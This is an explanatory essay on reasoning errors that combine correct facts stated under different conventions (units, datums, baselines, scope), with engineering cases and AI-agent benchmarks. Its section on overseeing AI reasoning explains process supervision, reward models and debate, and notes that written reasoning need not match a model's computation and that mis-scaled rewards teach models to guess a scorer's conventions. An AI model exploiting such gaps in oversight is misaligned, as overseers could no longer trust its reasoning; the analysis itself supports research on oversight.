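# Reasoning errors that combine correct facts stated under different definitions

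## How correct facts can add up to a wrong conclusion

A chain of reasoning can reach a false conclusion even when every fact in it is true. This can happen when two facts rest on different conventions. A convention here is the unit, zero point, reference frame or scope under which a source states a fact, such as feet or metres, height above one sea level or another, or the population within a city's limits or in the whole urban area. Combining two such facts as if they shared a convention is a definition mismatch. Checking each fact separately doesn't reveal the error, because it lies in the joining step, the step that combines two or more earlier facts.

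Surveyors, engineers and statisticians have long dealt with this error. It matters for AI safety because language models now carry out long tasks by writing out their reasoning in steps, many of which combine facts from different documents. Researchers have proposed overseeing such models by checking each step of the reasoning, or by having two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Both methods are meant to expose false statements, but reasoning that mixes definitions may not contain any.

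### Four forms

The simplest form is a mismatch of units, which differ only in scale. Suppose a bridge has a clearance of 14 feet and a truck is 4.5 metres tall. Someone who compares only the numbers will conclude that the truck fits, because 14 is more than 4.5. But 14 feet is about 4.27 metres, so the truck will hit the bridge. Multiplying one measurement by a fixed factor corrects the comparison.

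Two sources can also use the same unit but measure from different starting points. A datum is the agreed zero point or surface from which people measure heights or positions. The South Florida Water Management District recently moved its gauges from an old national datum to a newer one. In its *New Measuring Standard Improves Accuracy of Water Level Data*, a level of 12.5 feet at Lake Okeechobee becomes 11.25 feet. Anyone who compares an old reading directly with a new one will conclude that the lake has dropped fifteen inches, even though the water level has not changed. To compare the readings correctly, someone has to add or subtract the offset between the two datums.

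A reference frame is the origin, axes and state of motion relative to which a source gives positions and velocities. Suppose an aircraft flies at 800 km/h relative to the air, and its destination is 1,600 km away relative to the ground. Dividing the distance by the speed gives a flight time of two hours, but a headwind of 100 km/h reduces the aircraft's speed over the ground to 700 km/h, so the flight takes about two hours and seventeen minutes. Correcting the error requires the wind speed, which neither of the original facts includes.

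The scope of a term or statistic is what it counts in a given source. Suppose a police force records 3,000 burglaries in a city, and an almanac gives the city's population as 5 million. Together, these figures give a rate of 60 burglaries per 100,000 people. But if the police count stops at the city limits, where 1 million people live, and the almanac counts the whole metropolitan area, the true rate is 300 per 100,000. No conversion factor turns one population into the other, so someone has to suspect that the two sources define "the city" differently and then find the right count.

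### A house floor and a flood forecast

Suppose a forecast puts the crest of a flood in Broward County, on the coast north of Miami, at 3.20 m above NAVD 88, the North American Vertical Datum of 1988. The elevation certificate for a house there, a surveyor's form used for flood insurance, puts the floor at 3.50 m above NGVD 29, the National Geodetic Vertical Datum of 1929. The owner subtracts one number from the other, gets a margin of 0.30 m, about a foot, and leaves the furniture downstairs. The forecast and the house are invented, but the two datums are real and have different zero levels.

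The gap comes from how surveyors set up the older datum, NGVD 29. They tied it to mean sea level at 26 tide stations in the United States and Canada and wrongly assumed that the sea was equally high at all of them. The South Florida Water Management District's *FAQ's* on the change of datum list currents, wind, temperature, the shape of the seabed, air pressure and salinity among the causes of the old system's inaccuracies. The newer datum, NAVD 88, fixes only one point, the mean sea level at Father Point in Canada. Its zero surface is therefore above or below the old one by an amount that depends on the place. In South Florida it is above, so the same floor has a lower elevation in NAVD 88 than in NGVD 29.

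The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has computed an average shift of −1.51 feet (−0.46 m) for Broward County between the older datum, NGVD 29, and the newer one, NAVD 88. Broward County's *Vertical Datum* applies this shift to a floor listed at 10.0 feet on an existing certificate, which becomes 8.49 feet in NAVD 88. Survey marks just to the south show nearly the same shift. The US National Geodetic Survey, which established NGVD 29, no longer adjusts surveys to it, but the agency's sheets for these marks still list the old heights as superseded values. *The NGS Data Sheet* for a mark at the Turkey Point power plant gives a height of 2.549 m in NGVD 29 and 2.083 m in NAVD 88, a difference of 0.466 m. The sheet for a mark on Key Biscayne gives 1.121 m and 0.645 m, a difference of 0.476 m.

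So the floor is at 3.50 − 0.46 = 3.04 m in the forecast's datum. The water reaches 3.20 m and floods the house to a depth of 0.16 m.

A little algebra shows where the false margin came from. Let *f* and *w* be the heights of the floor and the water above any common surface, and let *z₂₉* and *z₈₈* be the heights of the two zeros above that same surface. The certificate gives *f* − *z₂₉* and the forecast gives *w* − *z₈₈*. Subtracting yields

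(*f* − *z₂₉*) − (*w* − *z₈₈*) = (*f* − *w*) + (*z₈₈* − *z₂₉*) = −0.16 + 0.46 = 0.30 m.

Subtracting the flood level from the floor height gives the correct clearance if both are measured from the same datum, whichever datum that is. When they are measured from different datums, the result also includes the gap between the two zeros, which looks like a safety margin. The result doesn't seem odd, because a floor 30 cm above a flood is ordinary.

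The same careless subtraction can also lead to the right conclusion. Across the water district, the shift ranges from about 0.6 to 1.6 feet (0.18 to 0.49 m). At the low end, the imaginary house's floor would stand at 3.32 m and stay dry, with 12 cm to spare instead of 30. On Marco Island, on the Gulf coast, the city tells owners to subtract 1.3 feet, and the house would take in about 10 cm of water. The conclusion is wrong only where the shift is larger than the apparent margin. For a particular address, the National Geodetic Survey's conversion tool, which uses the grids that the agency's *VERTCON 3.0* describes, is a better guide than a county average.

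This error can arise from ordinary documents. Broward County's current flood maps, in force since August 2014, use the new datum, while older certificates use the old one, and the county's databases contain heights in both. The City of Marco Island's *NGVD and NAVD Disclaimer* misleadingly calls the two datums "units of measurement". They are not units, so a reader who relied on that description and checked only that both heights were in feet would miss the problem.

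### Warming since when?

Temperature records have zero points too. Climate scientists mostly report anomalies, which are differences from the average of some base period, because they know the differences much more precisely than the actual temperatures. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, estimated the actual global average for 2025 at 15.08 °C, with a margin of about 0.5 °C. WMO (2026) gave a margin of only 0.13 °C for the anomaly. But an anomaly can't be interpreted without its base period, and agencies choose different ones.

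NASA's *Global Temperature* puts 2025 at 1.19 °C above the 1951–1980 average. In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Subtracting 1.19 from 1.5 to find how much warming is left gives 0.31 °C, which is wrong because the Paris limit is measured from 1850–1900, before most of the warming from industry. According to WMO's *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026), 2025 was about 1.43 °C above the 1850–1900 average, which leaves about 0.07 °C.

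Most of the gap between NASA's figure for 2025 (1.19 °C) and WMO's (1.43 °C) comes from their different baselines. The previous year's edition of NASA's *Global Temperature* gives the 2024 figure on both baselines, as 1.28 °C and 1.47 °C, so switching baselines adds 0.19 °C in NASA's data. Adding that to NASA's 2025 figure gives about 1.38 °C. The remaining 0.05 °C comes from data and method, since WMO averages eight datasets, including NASA's. Someone who noticed the gap might wrongly attribute all of it to disagreement among scientists.

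WMO's procedure is a fair model of how to combine figures correctly. It takes each dataset's anomaly relative to 1981–2010, adds 0.69 °C, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimate of the difference between that period and 1850–1900, and only then averages the results. The offset has an uncertainty of 0.12 °C, which accounts for most of the 0.13 °C uncertainty in the final figure. Converting between conventions therefore reduces accuracy, and a careful reasoner includes that loss in the uncertainty of the result. Similarly, Broward County cautions that a flood height converted from the old datum is no more accurate than the old survey was.

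Figures that share a baseline can still differ in scope. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts warming for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C. Compared with NASA's 1.19 °C for 2025, this looks like a rise of 0.28 °C in one year, but compared with WMO's own figure for 2025, the rise is 0.04 °C. Even the smaller rise comes from comparing nine months with twelve. The Paris limit introduces another mismatch because it concerns sustained warming, not a single hot year, so WMO's figure of about 1.55 °C for 2024 did not by itself breach the limit. Climate Central uses a five-year running average to judge how close the world is to passing the limit consistently.

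### Equivocation, and three errors that resemble it

Logicians have studied a close relative of this mistake, equivocation, since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines equivocation as an argument that exploits an ambiguous term which occurs at least twice, with one meaning the first time and another the second. The stock example claims that the end of life is death and that the end of life is happiness, and concludes that death is happiness. "End" means stopping in the first claim and purpose in the second. A sound syllogism of this type has three terms, and the middle term links the other two. If the middle term has two meanings, the argument has four terms and nothing links them, which is why equivocation is also traditionally called the fallacy of four terms.

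The flood example follows this pattern: every floor above 3.20 m stays dry, this floor is above 3.20 m, so this floor stays dry. "Above 3.20 m" refers to NAVD 88 in the first statement and to NGVD 29 in the second. Labels on real maps can be ambiguous too. NOAA's *Tidal Bench Marks* (2003), a sheet for Miami Beach from the US ocean and weather agency, notes that some early topographic maps labelled NGVD 29 "Mean Sea Level", which is also the name of a tidal datum, the local average sea level over a 19-year period. Based on the heights on that sheet, local mean sea level at Miami Beach is 0.29 m below the NAVD 88 zero. On nearby Key Biscayne, the NGVD 29 zero is 0.48 m below the NAVD 88 zero. Two careful people could therefore both give a height "above mean sea level" for the same point and differ by nearly 20 cm.

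Aristotle described a second fallacy, *secundum quid*, that is perhaps even closer. The arguer drops a qualification, for example by treating a spruce with green needles as green all over, although its trunk is brown. Aristotle thought the fallacy was possible because the difference between the qualified and unqualified statements can be minute. The same thing happens in the flood example, where dropping a few words turns "3.50 m above NGVD 29" into "3.50 m".

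The comparison has limits. Textbook equivocation depends on an ambiguous word, and readers can learn to watch for such words. *Notes to Fallacies* (Hansen, 2024) records that the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately compiled a 50-page appendix on 30 or more terms "peculiarly liable to be used ambiguously". No such list could include "3.50 m". Textbook examples also tend to end in absurdities, which prompt readers to look for the error. A margin of 0.30 m is plausible, so it gives readers no reason to recheck the argument.

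A definition mismatch is easy to confuse with three more familiar errors, which need different repairs. If the surveyor had misread the level and the floor was not at 3.50 m in any datum, the argument would have a false premise, which checking the certificate against the house would reveal. If the owner had calculated 3.50 − 3.20 as 0.50, that would be an arithmetic error, which redoing the calculation would reveal. The third error is an invalid rule of inference, such as arguing that a house floods if the river rises above its floor, this house flooded, and therefore the river rose above its floor. That inference is invalid whichever datum is used, because something else, such as a burst pipe, may have caused the flood. In the original flood example, the certificate is accurate, the subtraction is correct, and subtracting one height from another is a sound way to compare them.

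This kind of error is not entirely distinct from a false premise. The owner's reasoning can also be described as relying on a hidden premise, "both heights use the same datum", which is false. But because nobody wrote that premise down, a fact-checker has no sentence to reject. If the owner had written "the floor is 3.50 m above NAVD 88", that would have been an ordinary false statement, which anyone with the certificate could have caught. The same confusion can therefore be easy or hard to catch, depending on how much of the reasoning is written down.

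### Where the source puts the convention

How easy the error is to avoid also depends on where the convention is stated, if it is stated at all. The easiest case is when it appears beside the fact. For example, the National Geodetic Survey's sheets list each height on the same line as its datum and unit. A person or model that mixes up two of these heights had the information needed to avoid the error but did not use it.

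The convention behind a figure is often elsewhere in the source. NASA's page shows "1.19 °C" as a headline figure and gives the base period, 1951 to 1980, in the text below. A search tool that returns only the headline, or a colleague who copies only that figure into a spreadsheet, omits the base period. This kind of loss is most likely when the definition is in a footnote, methods section or column note, where definitions of scope tend to appear.

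In the last case, the source does not state its convention. A builder's note might read only "floor 3.50 m", and the datum cannot be recovered from that. Outside knowledge may help. For example, a Broward certificate from the 1990s almost certainly uses NGVD 29. Without such knowledge, giving a single confident number is a mistake even if it happens to be correct. The right response is to ask which datum was used, or to give the answer for both and state the assumption behind each.

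A fact can move from the first case to the last as people and programs copy it. The certificate listed the datum beside the height, but the summary of the certificate included only the height, so anyone who reads only the summary is in the same position as the builder.

### Reasoning in steps, and ways to oversee it

A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. For the flood, it might read "The crest will reach 3.20 m. The floor is at 3.50 m. 3.50 − 3.20 = 0.30 m. The house stays dry." The third step is the joining step, but the model had already dropped the labels when it copied out the first two. Written steps give an overseer something to inspect beyond the answer, but they are an imperfect record because the text need not match the computation that produced the answer.

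Outcome supervision means training or selecting a model by whether its final answer is right. It is easy to apply when an answer key exists. In Broward County, the flood chain would be marked wrong, but if the house were in the part of the water district where the shift is only 0.18 m, the same chain would be marked correct. A model that meets many problems like the second is rewarded for ignoring datums. Outcome supervision also helps little when nobody knows the answer yet, as is usually the case with a forecast.

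Process supervision judges each reasoning step instead. A person or another model marks every step in the chain, and training then favours sound steps over correct answers reached by luck. This is attractive for safety because it rewards reasoning people can follow, and it can work when the final answer isn't known. But a checker that reads the flood chain one line at a time may find no error, so much depends on how much of the chain the checker considers at once.

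Marking steps by hand is slow, so developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step of another model's reasoning. A PRM typically reads the problem and the steps so far, then gives the latest step a score, often interpreted as the probability that the step is correct. Developers can use these scores as rewards during training, or combine them to pick the best of many attempted solutions. If they combine the scores by multiplying them or taking the lowest, one low score gives the whole solution a low score. But a PRM learns which steps deserve low scores from its training labels, so if the labellers accepted steps that combine measurements from different datums, the PRM is unlikely to catch the error.

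Debate instead has two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge weaker than either of them, which can be a person or a smaller model, decides who won. The judge need not be able to solve the problem alone. The hope is that the other side can point out a flaw in a debater's case, and that seeing the flaw is then much easier than finding it. On the flood question, the debater for "the house floods" could quote the two datum labels and the size of the shift, and a judge with no training in surveying could follow. This depends on the debater noticing the mismatch and on the labels still being available to quote. Some versions add cross-examination, in which one side questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later exchange. A debater whose case requires "sea level" to mean two things then has to commit to one of them early.

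## Records of the error in engineering and in the work of AI agents

Definition mismatches caused the loss of a NASA spacecraft and left floodwalls in New Orleans too low. The inquiries that followed describe which checks real organisations ran and why those checks missed the error, details that an invented flood forecast cannot provide. Records of AI agents are newer and much less clear about causes, but they include many runs in which nearly every command worked and the answer was still wrong.

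### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit around Mars. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) did the navigation. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a file of numbers passed between the two teams.

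The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressed unevenly on its lopsided solar array, and the wheels sped up to compensate, so small thrusters fired from time to time to let them slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file that the navigators used to update the trajectory.

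The software wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds, but the file's specification required newton seconds, and the navigation software read the numbers as newton seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing listed as 10 had delivered about 44.5 newton seconds, but the navigation software counted only 10. The joining step, which added these pushes to the spacecraft's calculated path, therefore included less than a quarter of each one.

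One team's thruster figures were correct in pounds, and the other team's trajectory model was correct for metric input. A second copy of the impulse calculation, aboard the spacecraft, used metric units and was correct. But the file had an official unit, given in a separate specification. Anyone who read the file by that specification was reading false statements, so this case is on the border between a definition mismatch and a false premise. Someone with no knowledge of orbits could have found the error by comparing the file with its specification. The board recommended such an audit for the next spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, which was already on its way.

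Each missing push was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The last course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before the engine burn it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive down to about 80 km. When engineers later redid the calculation with the right units, they got 57 km.

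The error could have been caught many times. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end against the file's specification. Formatting faults kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months of the flight. They began using repaired files in April 1999 and saw within a week that the files understated the pushes. But they couldn't easily measure by how much, because radio tracking showed only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to that line. Estimates from one type of tracking data kept placing the spacecraft closer to Mars than other estimates did, and nobody resolved the disagreement.

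The navigators raised these problems by email rather than through the project's formal system for reporting anomalies. They also didn't know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending back its own figures for the velocity changes. According to NASA, an early comparison of those figures with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem. The navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, four days after the loss, and the unit error was discovered two days later. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, regretted "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

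The warning signs were there for months, but the people who saw them didn't know the spacecraft well enough to interpret them, and those who did hadn't understood the concern.

### Floodwalls in New Orleans and a bridge on the Rhine

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, a task force studied the failed defences and found errors in how engineers had set the heights of the structures. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2009) summarised the lessons in a circular. Designers had calculated the required wall heights relative to a water-level datum, but in some cases builders measured the same number of feet from a geodetic datum, a reference surface that surveyors extend across the land from mark to mark.

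The design height was correct for its own datum, and the surveying could be accurate for the other one. The error occurred when someone used the design height at the building site without converting it to the other datum. The wall was then too low by the difference between the two zeros, which published accounts put at roughly one to two feet. The name of the older national datum had encouraged the confusion. NGVD 29 was called the "Sea Level Datum of 1929" until the early 1970s, and many engineers continued to treat its zero as local mean sea level.

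The construction documents also often relied on superseded heights for survey marks, which surveyors periodically recalculate. Land around New Orleans sinks, so a mark may now be lower than its old published height. A crew that starts from the old height will build too low even if it reads its instruments correctly. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers found that design documents typically gave only one benchmark, which left crews without a second mark to check it against. An inspector who compared the finished wall with the drawings would probably have passed it, because the drawings used the same outdated height.

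Several of the canal walls collapsed before the water reached their tops, so the low walls were not the main reason the city flooded. Even so, this is the example of the error most similar to the flooded house in Broward County.

In 2003, according to press accounts, engineers were building a bridge over the Rhine between Laufenburg in Germany and the Swiss town of the same name. Germany measures heights from sea level at Amsterdam and Switzerland from sea level at Marseille, and the two reference levels differ by 27 cm. The engineers knew this but applied the correction with the wrong sign, which doubled the gap to 54 cm. The mistake was noticed only during construction.

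Each country's survey was correct, and so was the size of the offset. The mistake was partly an ordinary slip in arithmetic, because someone had noticed that the two countries used different conventions. But a check that sounds sensible would have missed it. If a reviewer had asked whether the design allowed for the difference in sea levels, the truthful answer would have been yes. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to trace a single height from one bank to the other.

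These cases show that careful organisations make the error and that it can survive years of review. They are almost no evidence of how often it happens, because organisations hold inquiries after disasters, but an engineer who spots two datums on a drawing and fixes one of them rarely leaves a record. Mismatches that cause no harm also go uncounted.

### Map analysis by AI agents

For AI, the closest thing to a record of this kind comes from map analysis. A geographic information system (GIS) is software for storing and analysing map data. The data come in layers, such as roads or flood zones. Each layer has a coordinate reference system (CRS), which consists of the datum, projection and units that give its coordinates their meaning. Two layers in different systems can both be accurate and still not line up, and software may combine them anyway and return a number.

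*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on 349 tasks of this sort. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools and reads the results until it decides it has finished. The tasks came from GIS Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum for practitioners. To stop the models from recalling published answers, the researchers adapted each question to public data from one of six regions, including New York City, South Florida and the western Netherlands.

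In one task, an agent must calculate what share of the area within 400 m of each New York census tract is parkland. The city's usual coordinate system uses feet. An agent that enters 400 in that system will measure a zone 122 m wide and get a believable percentage.

Every agent had the same 128 tools and could make up to 50 calls per task, while the reference solutions needed 11.7 on average. A program, not a human or AI judge, scored each task by comparing the agent's output file with the correct one. It required the right columns, the right CRS and numbers within about 0.01% of the reference. This tolerance allows for rounding differences but not unit errors, however well the agent explains its work.

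The best agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 32.7% of the tasks, and the weakest, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, solved 12.3%. The average was 23.8%. GIS experts had tagged each task in advance with the traps it contained, and many tasks had several. The table shows the share of successful attempts, pooled over the six models. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the overall average.

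| Trap | Tasks with the tag | Success with the tag | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty shapes in the map data | 113 | 0.152 | about 0.28 |
| CRS mismatch | 244 | 0.220 | about 0.28 |
| Codes that stand for missing data | 90 | 0.241 | about 0.24 |
| Unclear boundaries | 180 | 0.27–0.28 | about 0.20 |
| Unit mismatch | 47 | 0.27–0.28 | about 0.23 |

The average model's success rate was about six percentage points lower on tasks tagged with the CRS trap than on the other tasks. Comparing the tagged tasks' rate of 0.220 with the overall rate of 0.238 understates this gap, because the overall rate includes the 244 tagged tasks. They account for about 53.7 of the 83.1 tasks that an average model solved, which leaves 29.4 successes on the other 105 tasks, a rate of 0.28.

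Task type doesn't explain the gap. Some types of analysis were harder than others, but if success depended only on type, the tagged tasks would have scored about 0.24 and the untagged ones about 0.23. Faulty shapes are a more plausible explanation. Agents did worst on the 113 tasks that had them, and many of those tasks probably carry the CRS tag too. If all of them do, the faulty shapes alone could produce the whole gap. A smaller overlap would explain part of it. The six models also attempted the same tasks, once each, so the 2,094 attempts are weaker evidence than the same number of attempts at different tasks would be.

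A tag marks a trap in the task but doesn't show whether an agent made the error. Agents did slightly better on tasks with the unit tag than on the rest, perhaps partly because the instructions often remove the ambiguity. All six models solved a task about destinations within one mile, for example, but its instructions gave the conversion to 1,609.344 m. The researchers also removed tasks they found ambiguous, and the instructions specify the required output, usually including its CRS. A colleague asking for the same analysis might give none of these details, so the benchmark may be easier for agents than ordinary work.

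### Clean runs with wrong answers

Pothuri and colleagues compared the operations in each run with those in the reference solution. Depending on the model, the agents performed between 68% and 83% of the required operations but solved 12% to 33% of the tasks. For the three commercial models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 3% to 4% of tool calls returned errors.

The researchers labelled the diagnostic notes on 1,381 failed runs, giving some more than one label. A required operation was missing in 28.3% of the runs, and the operations were in the wrong order in 18.4%. Only 38 runs (2.8%) were labelled as having a gap in the CRS or in the conversion between systems, but this low share may not mean that the error is rare.

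That conclusion is premature because CRS errors can fall under other labels. An agent that never converts a layer has left out a required operation, and one that converts it after measuring has the order wrong. In another 14.1% of the failed runs, labelled "complete but unexplained", the agent performed every required operation in a valid order but got the wrong result, and the list of tools it used showed no cause. Notes on a further 16.8% didn't identify any cause.

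The researchers' comparison of operations can also miss a textbook CRS mismatch. If the reference solution converts two layers to a common system and the agent converts only one, the agent still gets full credit for conversion. The comparison also ignores the settings of a call, so converting a layer to the wrong system counts too. It is unknown how many of the 195 unexplained runs contain such a mismatch. The true share of CRS errors is probably above 2.8%, but these records can't show how far above.

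In one failed run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to place a point inside each San Francisco neighbourhood, using a particular projected coordinate system for the calculation. It chose the points first and converted the map afterwards, which put them in different places from the reference. The mistake caused no error in any of its 14 calls, but the output scored zero for closeness. The scoring was strict, since these points also lay inside the neighbourhoods and many users would have been happy with them.

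The failure in a New York task is less debatable. Agents had to clip the city's shoreline to the borough boundaries, measure the pieces in the city's coordinate reference system (CRS) and report the lengths in metres, then return the lines in the CRS of the original shoreline file. Five of the six models failed to preserve the original CRS. The next person or program to use the file may assume that it is in the CRS the task specified, although the layer isn't false as long as its CRS label stays with it. GeoContra, an automatic check that a later section describes, addresses errors of this general kind.

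All of these runs date from July 2026, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the success rates no longer show what the best agents can do. The way the researchers built their answer key gives some evidence about a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was not among the six agents tested. It wrote the reference solutions and checked them with its own code. An automated check then looked for faults such as misspelled settings, and three GIS experts then traced the solutions by hand, inspecting the intermediate results.

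The experts found defects that the automated checks had missed. Some solutions had measured areas and distances in degrees. Others had calculated slopes from elevation data before applying a map projection. Slope is rise divided by run, so if heights are in metres and positions are in degrees, the calculation mixes two units. These solutions had run successfully and produced plausible output. Their defects are definition mismatches in the strict sense, which a stronger model made and a first round of review missed. Pothuri and colleagues describe only the kinds of defect, so this is evidence that the error persists in newer models, but it doesn't show how common the error is. Step-by-step checking worked here, though the checkers were specialists who looked at the data as well as the list of steps.

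### Why textbook problems may hide the error

In physics benchmarks, by contrast, unit errors seem rare compared with conceptual ones. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 520 calculation problems from 17 textbooks on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers of 17 language models into eight kinds of error. Each model made between 0 and 6 errors of units or dimensions, and between 123 and 325 errors in which it misused a concept or a physical model. The totals across all the models were 49 and 3,763, or about one unit error for every 77 conceptual ones.

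Textbook problems rarely require a model to combine facts from two sources, so the low rate of unit errors on them doesn't show that definition mismatches are a minor problem. One author usually writes the whole problem, states each quantity in consistent units and defines the symbols before using them. The physicists who prepared the benchmark also removed ambiguous questions, and the models had instructions to use only the symbols given. Many answers are formulas, with no number to convert, and the scoring method converts the units of numerical answers before comparing them with the key.

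The error categories also fit this error poorly. The instructions to GPT-4o define a unit error as a wrong conversion or an equation whose two sides have different dimensions. Subtracting heights measured from different datums is neither, since both heights are in metres and the result is a length.

One of the published examples shows how a mismatch of definitions can be classified as a different kind of error. The problem asks how long a particle survives before it decays into two identical lighter ones, given a constant *μ* for the strength of the interaction. Some physicists write such interactions with a factor of one half to account for the identical particles. A standard rule then gives *μ* as the amplitude, the quantity whose square determines the decay rate. The problem leaves out the half, so the correct amplitude is 2*μ*, but OpenAI's o3 used *μ*. Its decay rate was therefore a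 quarter of the correct value, and its lifetime was four times the correct value.

The benchmark reasonably classifies o3's answer as a mathematical or logical mistake. It could equally be called a definition mismatch, because o3 applied a rule that is correct for one definition of *μ* to a problem that used the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right answer by first rewriting the interaction in the form the rule requires. It is unknown how many of the other mathematical and conceptual errors are like this. Probably most are not, but the 49 unit errors can't be taken as an upper limit on the number of definition mismatches.

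The labels also may not be fully reliable. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a grader of the same kind of answers, and its grades correlated at only 0.56 with those of human experts, compared with 0.90 for their own scoring method. The models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now several generations old.

### When the scorer mixes the scales

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers gave agents 18 problems from Chinese and international modelling contests, in which students have a few days to turn a loosely worded real-world question into numbers. The agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much closer to today's best models. These two scored 64.6% and 63.1% for how closely their answers matched those in prize-winning student papers. In discussing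 how to train better models, the researchers remark that "many losses are unit and scale mismatches".

According to the detailed analysis in the same paper, many low scores arose because an agent and the reference paper had expressed a quantity on different scales, and the scoring program compared the two numbers directly. Most of the trouble did not come from agents getting their units wrong, although that remark, read alone, suggests that they often do.

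The clearest example is a problem about tourism in Juneau, Alaska, that requires a sustainability score but doesn't specify its range. The reference answer is 1.007. GPT-5.5 gave 0.900, DeepSeek V4.1 gave 0.706 and Fable 5.1 gave 79.1, with a stated scale of 0 to 100. Dividing Fable's score by 100 would give 0.791, between the other two models' scores, but the three might still not be comparable because each agent chose its own criteria for sustainability. The researchers concluded that Fable's answer was not wrong and that the problem should have specified the range.

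Differences in scope caused similar trouble. In another problem, the reference used a grid of 6 by 6 cells for a region that agents divided into hundreds, so the reference's cell counts cannot be compared with the agents'.

In these examples, the agent's number was defensible on one scale and the reference was right on another. The definition mismatch arose in the scoring program, which combined the two. When Wu and colleagues corrected their scoring, partly by dropping quantities with no agreed unit, every entry's score rose, by between 0.05 and 2.62 percentage points. A separate check for impossible answers disqualified seven, only one of which involved invalid units. This lends little support to the idea that unit errors explain most of the lost points, though the sample is small and the check would miss any mismatch that gave a plausible number.

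The episode matters for oversight because training often uses scores of this kind as rewards. A model that loses points for a correctly labelled 79.1 learns to guess the scorer's scale. The reward doesn't teach it to state its own scale clearly or to check the scales of the numbers it combines.

All of these agents worked on test problems that had prepared data and a correct answer. To find the same error in a deployed system, such as one that calculates medicine doses or summarises company accounts, an investigator would need the source documents with their units and definitions intact, and a record of the steps in which the model combined them. If the log contains only the numbers that the model copied out, the investigator cannot tell whether a dose is wrong because of mismatched units or definitions or because the model misread a digit.

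## Experiments on whether models keep track of units and definitions

Recent language models usually apply a convention correctly when it appears next to the fact. They make many more mistakes when the definition is on another page of the source. When the source gives no convention at all, they tend to pick one without saying so. Researchers couldn't separate these cases using the records of AI agents, but they can in experiments, where they can ask the same question with and without the definition. Few of these experiments require a model to combine facts from two documents, so most test the skills needed to avoid a definition mismatch rather than whether models avoid one when combining facts.

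### Conventions stated beside the fact

Language models used to struggle even with definitions stated in the prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models did worse, included one that redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Xudong Shen, who submitted the task, expected larger models to be more likely to use the usual meaning. The smallest model in every family beat chance, but in more than half of the families the largest model did no better than chance.

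Some newer models have largely overcome this. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave three models 1,244 of these redefinition items. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the wording of the questions alone didn't reveal the redefined meanings.

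Most models also handle simple unit conversions well. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) restated the quantities in 1,000 word problems in smaller units, so that 2 m became 200 cm, but still asked for the answer in the original unit. Four of the five systems tested, three of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored between 97.1% and 99.9%. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, scored 69.9%. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 cm each, and the question asks for the total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 cm but then answered "3630 meters".

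Of that model's 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. Its typical reply was about 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 53 to 205 for the other systems, so it may have made errors partly because it wrote out so little of the conversion.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests that models may not convert exactly when they compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Their accuracy fell as the quantities became closer, and rough cues from the numbers and units explained their answers better than exact conversion. A 4.5 m truck and a 14-foot bridge are close enough in height for this shortcut to be risky. But the experiments tested single comparisons, and models that write out their reasoning may do better.

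Models also do well on much harder problems when the conventions are explicit. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem. However, the researchers had first tried the problems on Claude Sonnet 5, found that some problems left conventions unspecified, and added them. For one problem, they specified the direction of a path and the order of the entries in a matrix. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how models would handle the same problems as a physicist might first write them down. Even strong models sometimes got a convention wrong or replaced the requested result with a familiar one from a textbook.

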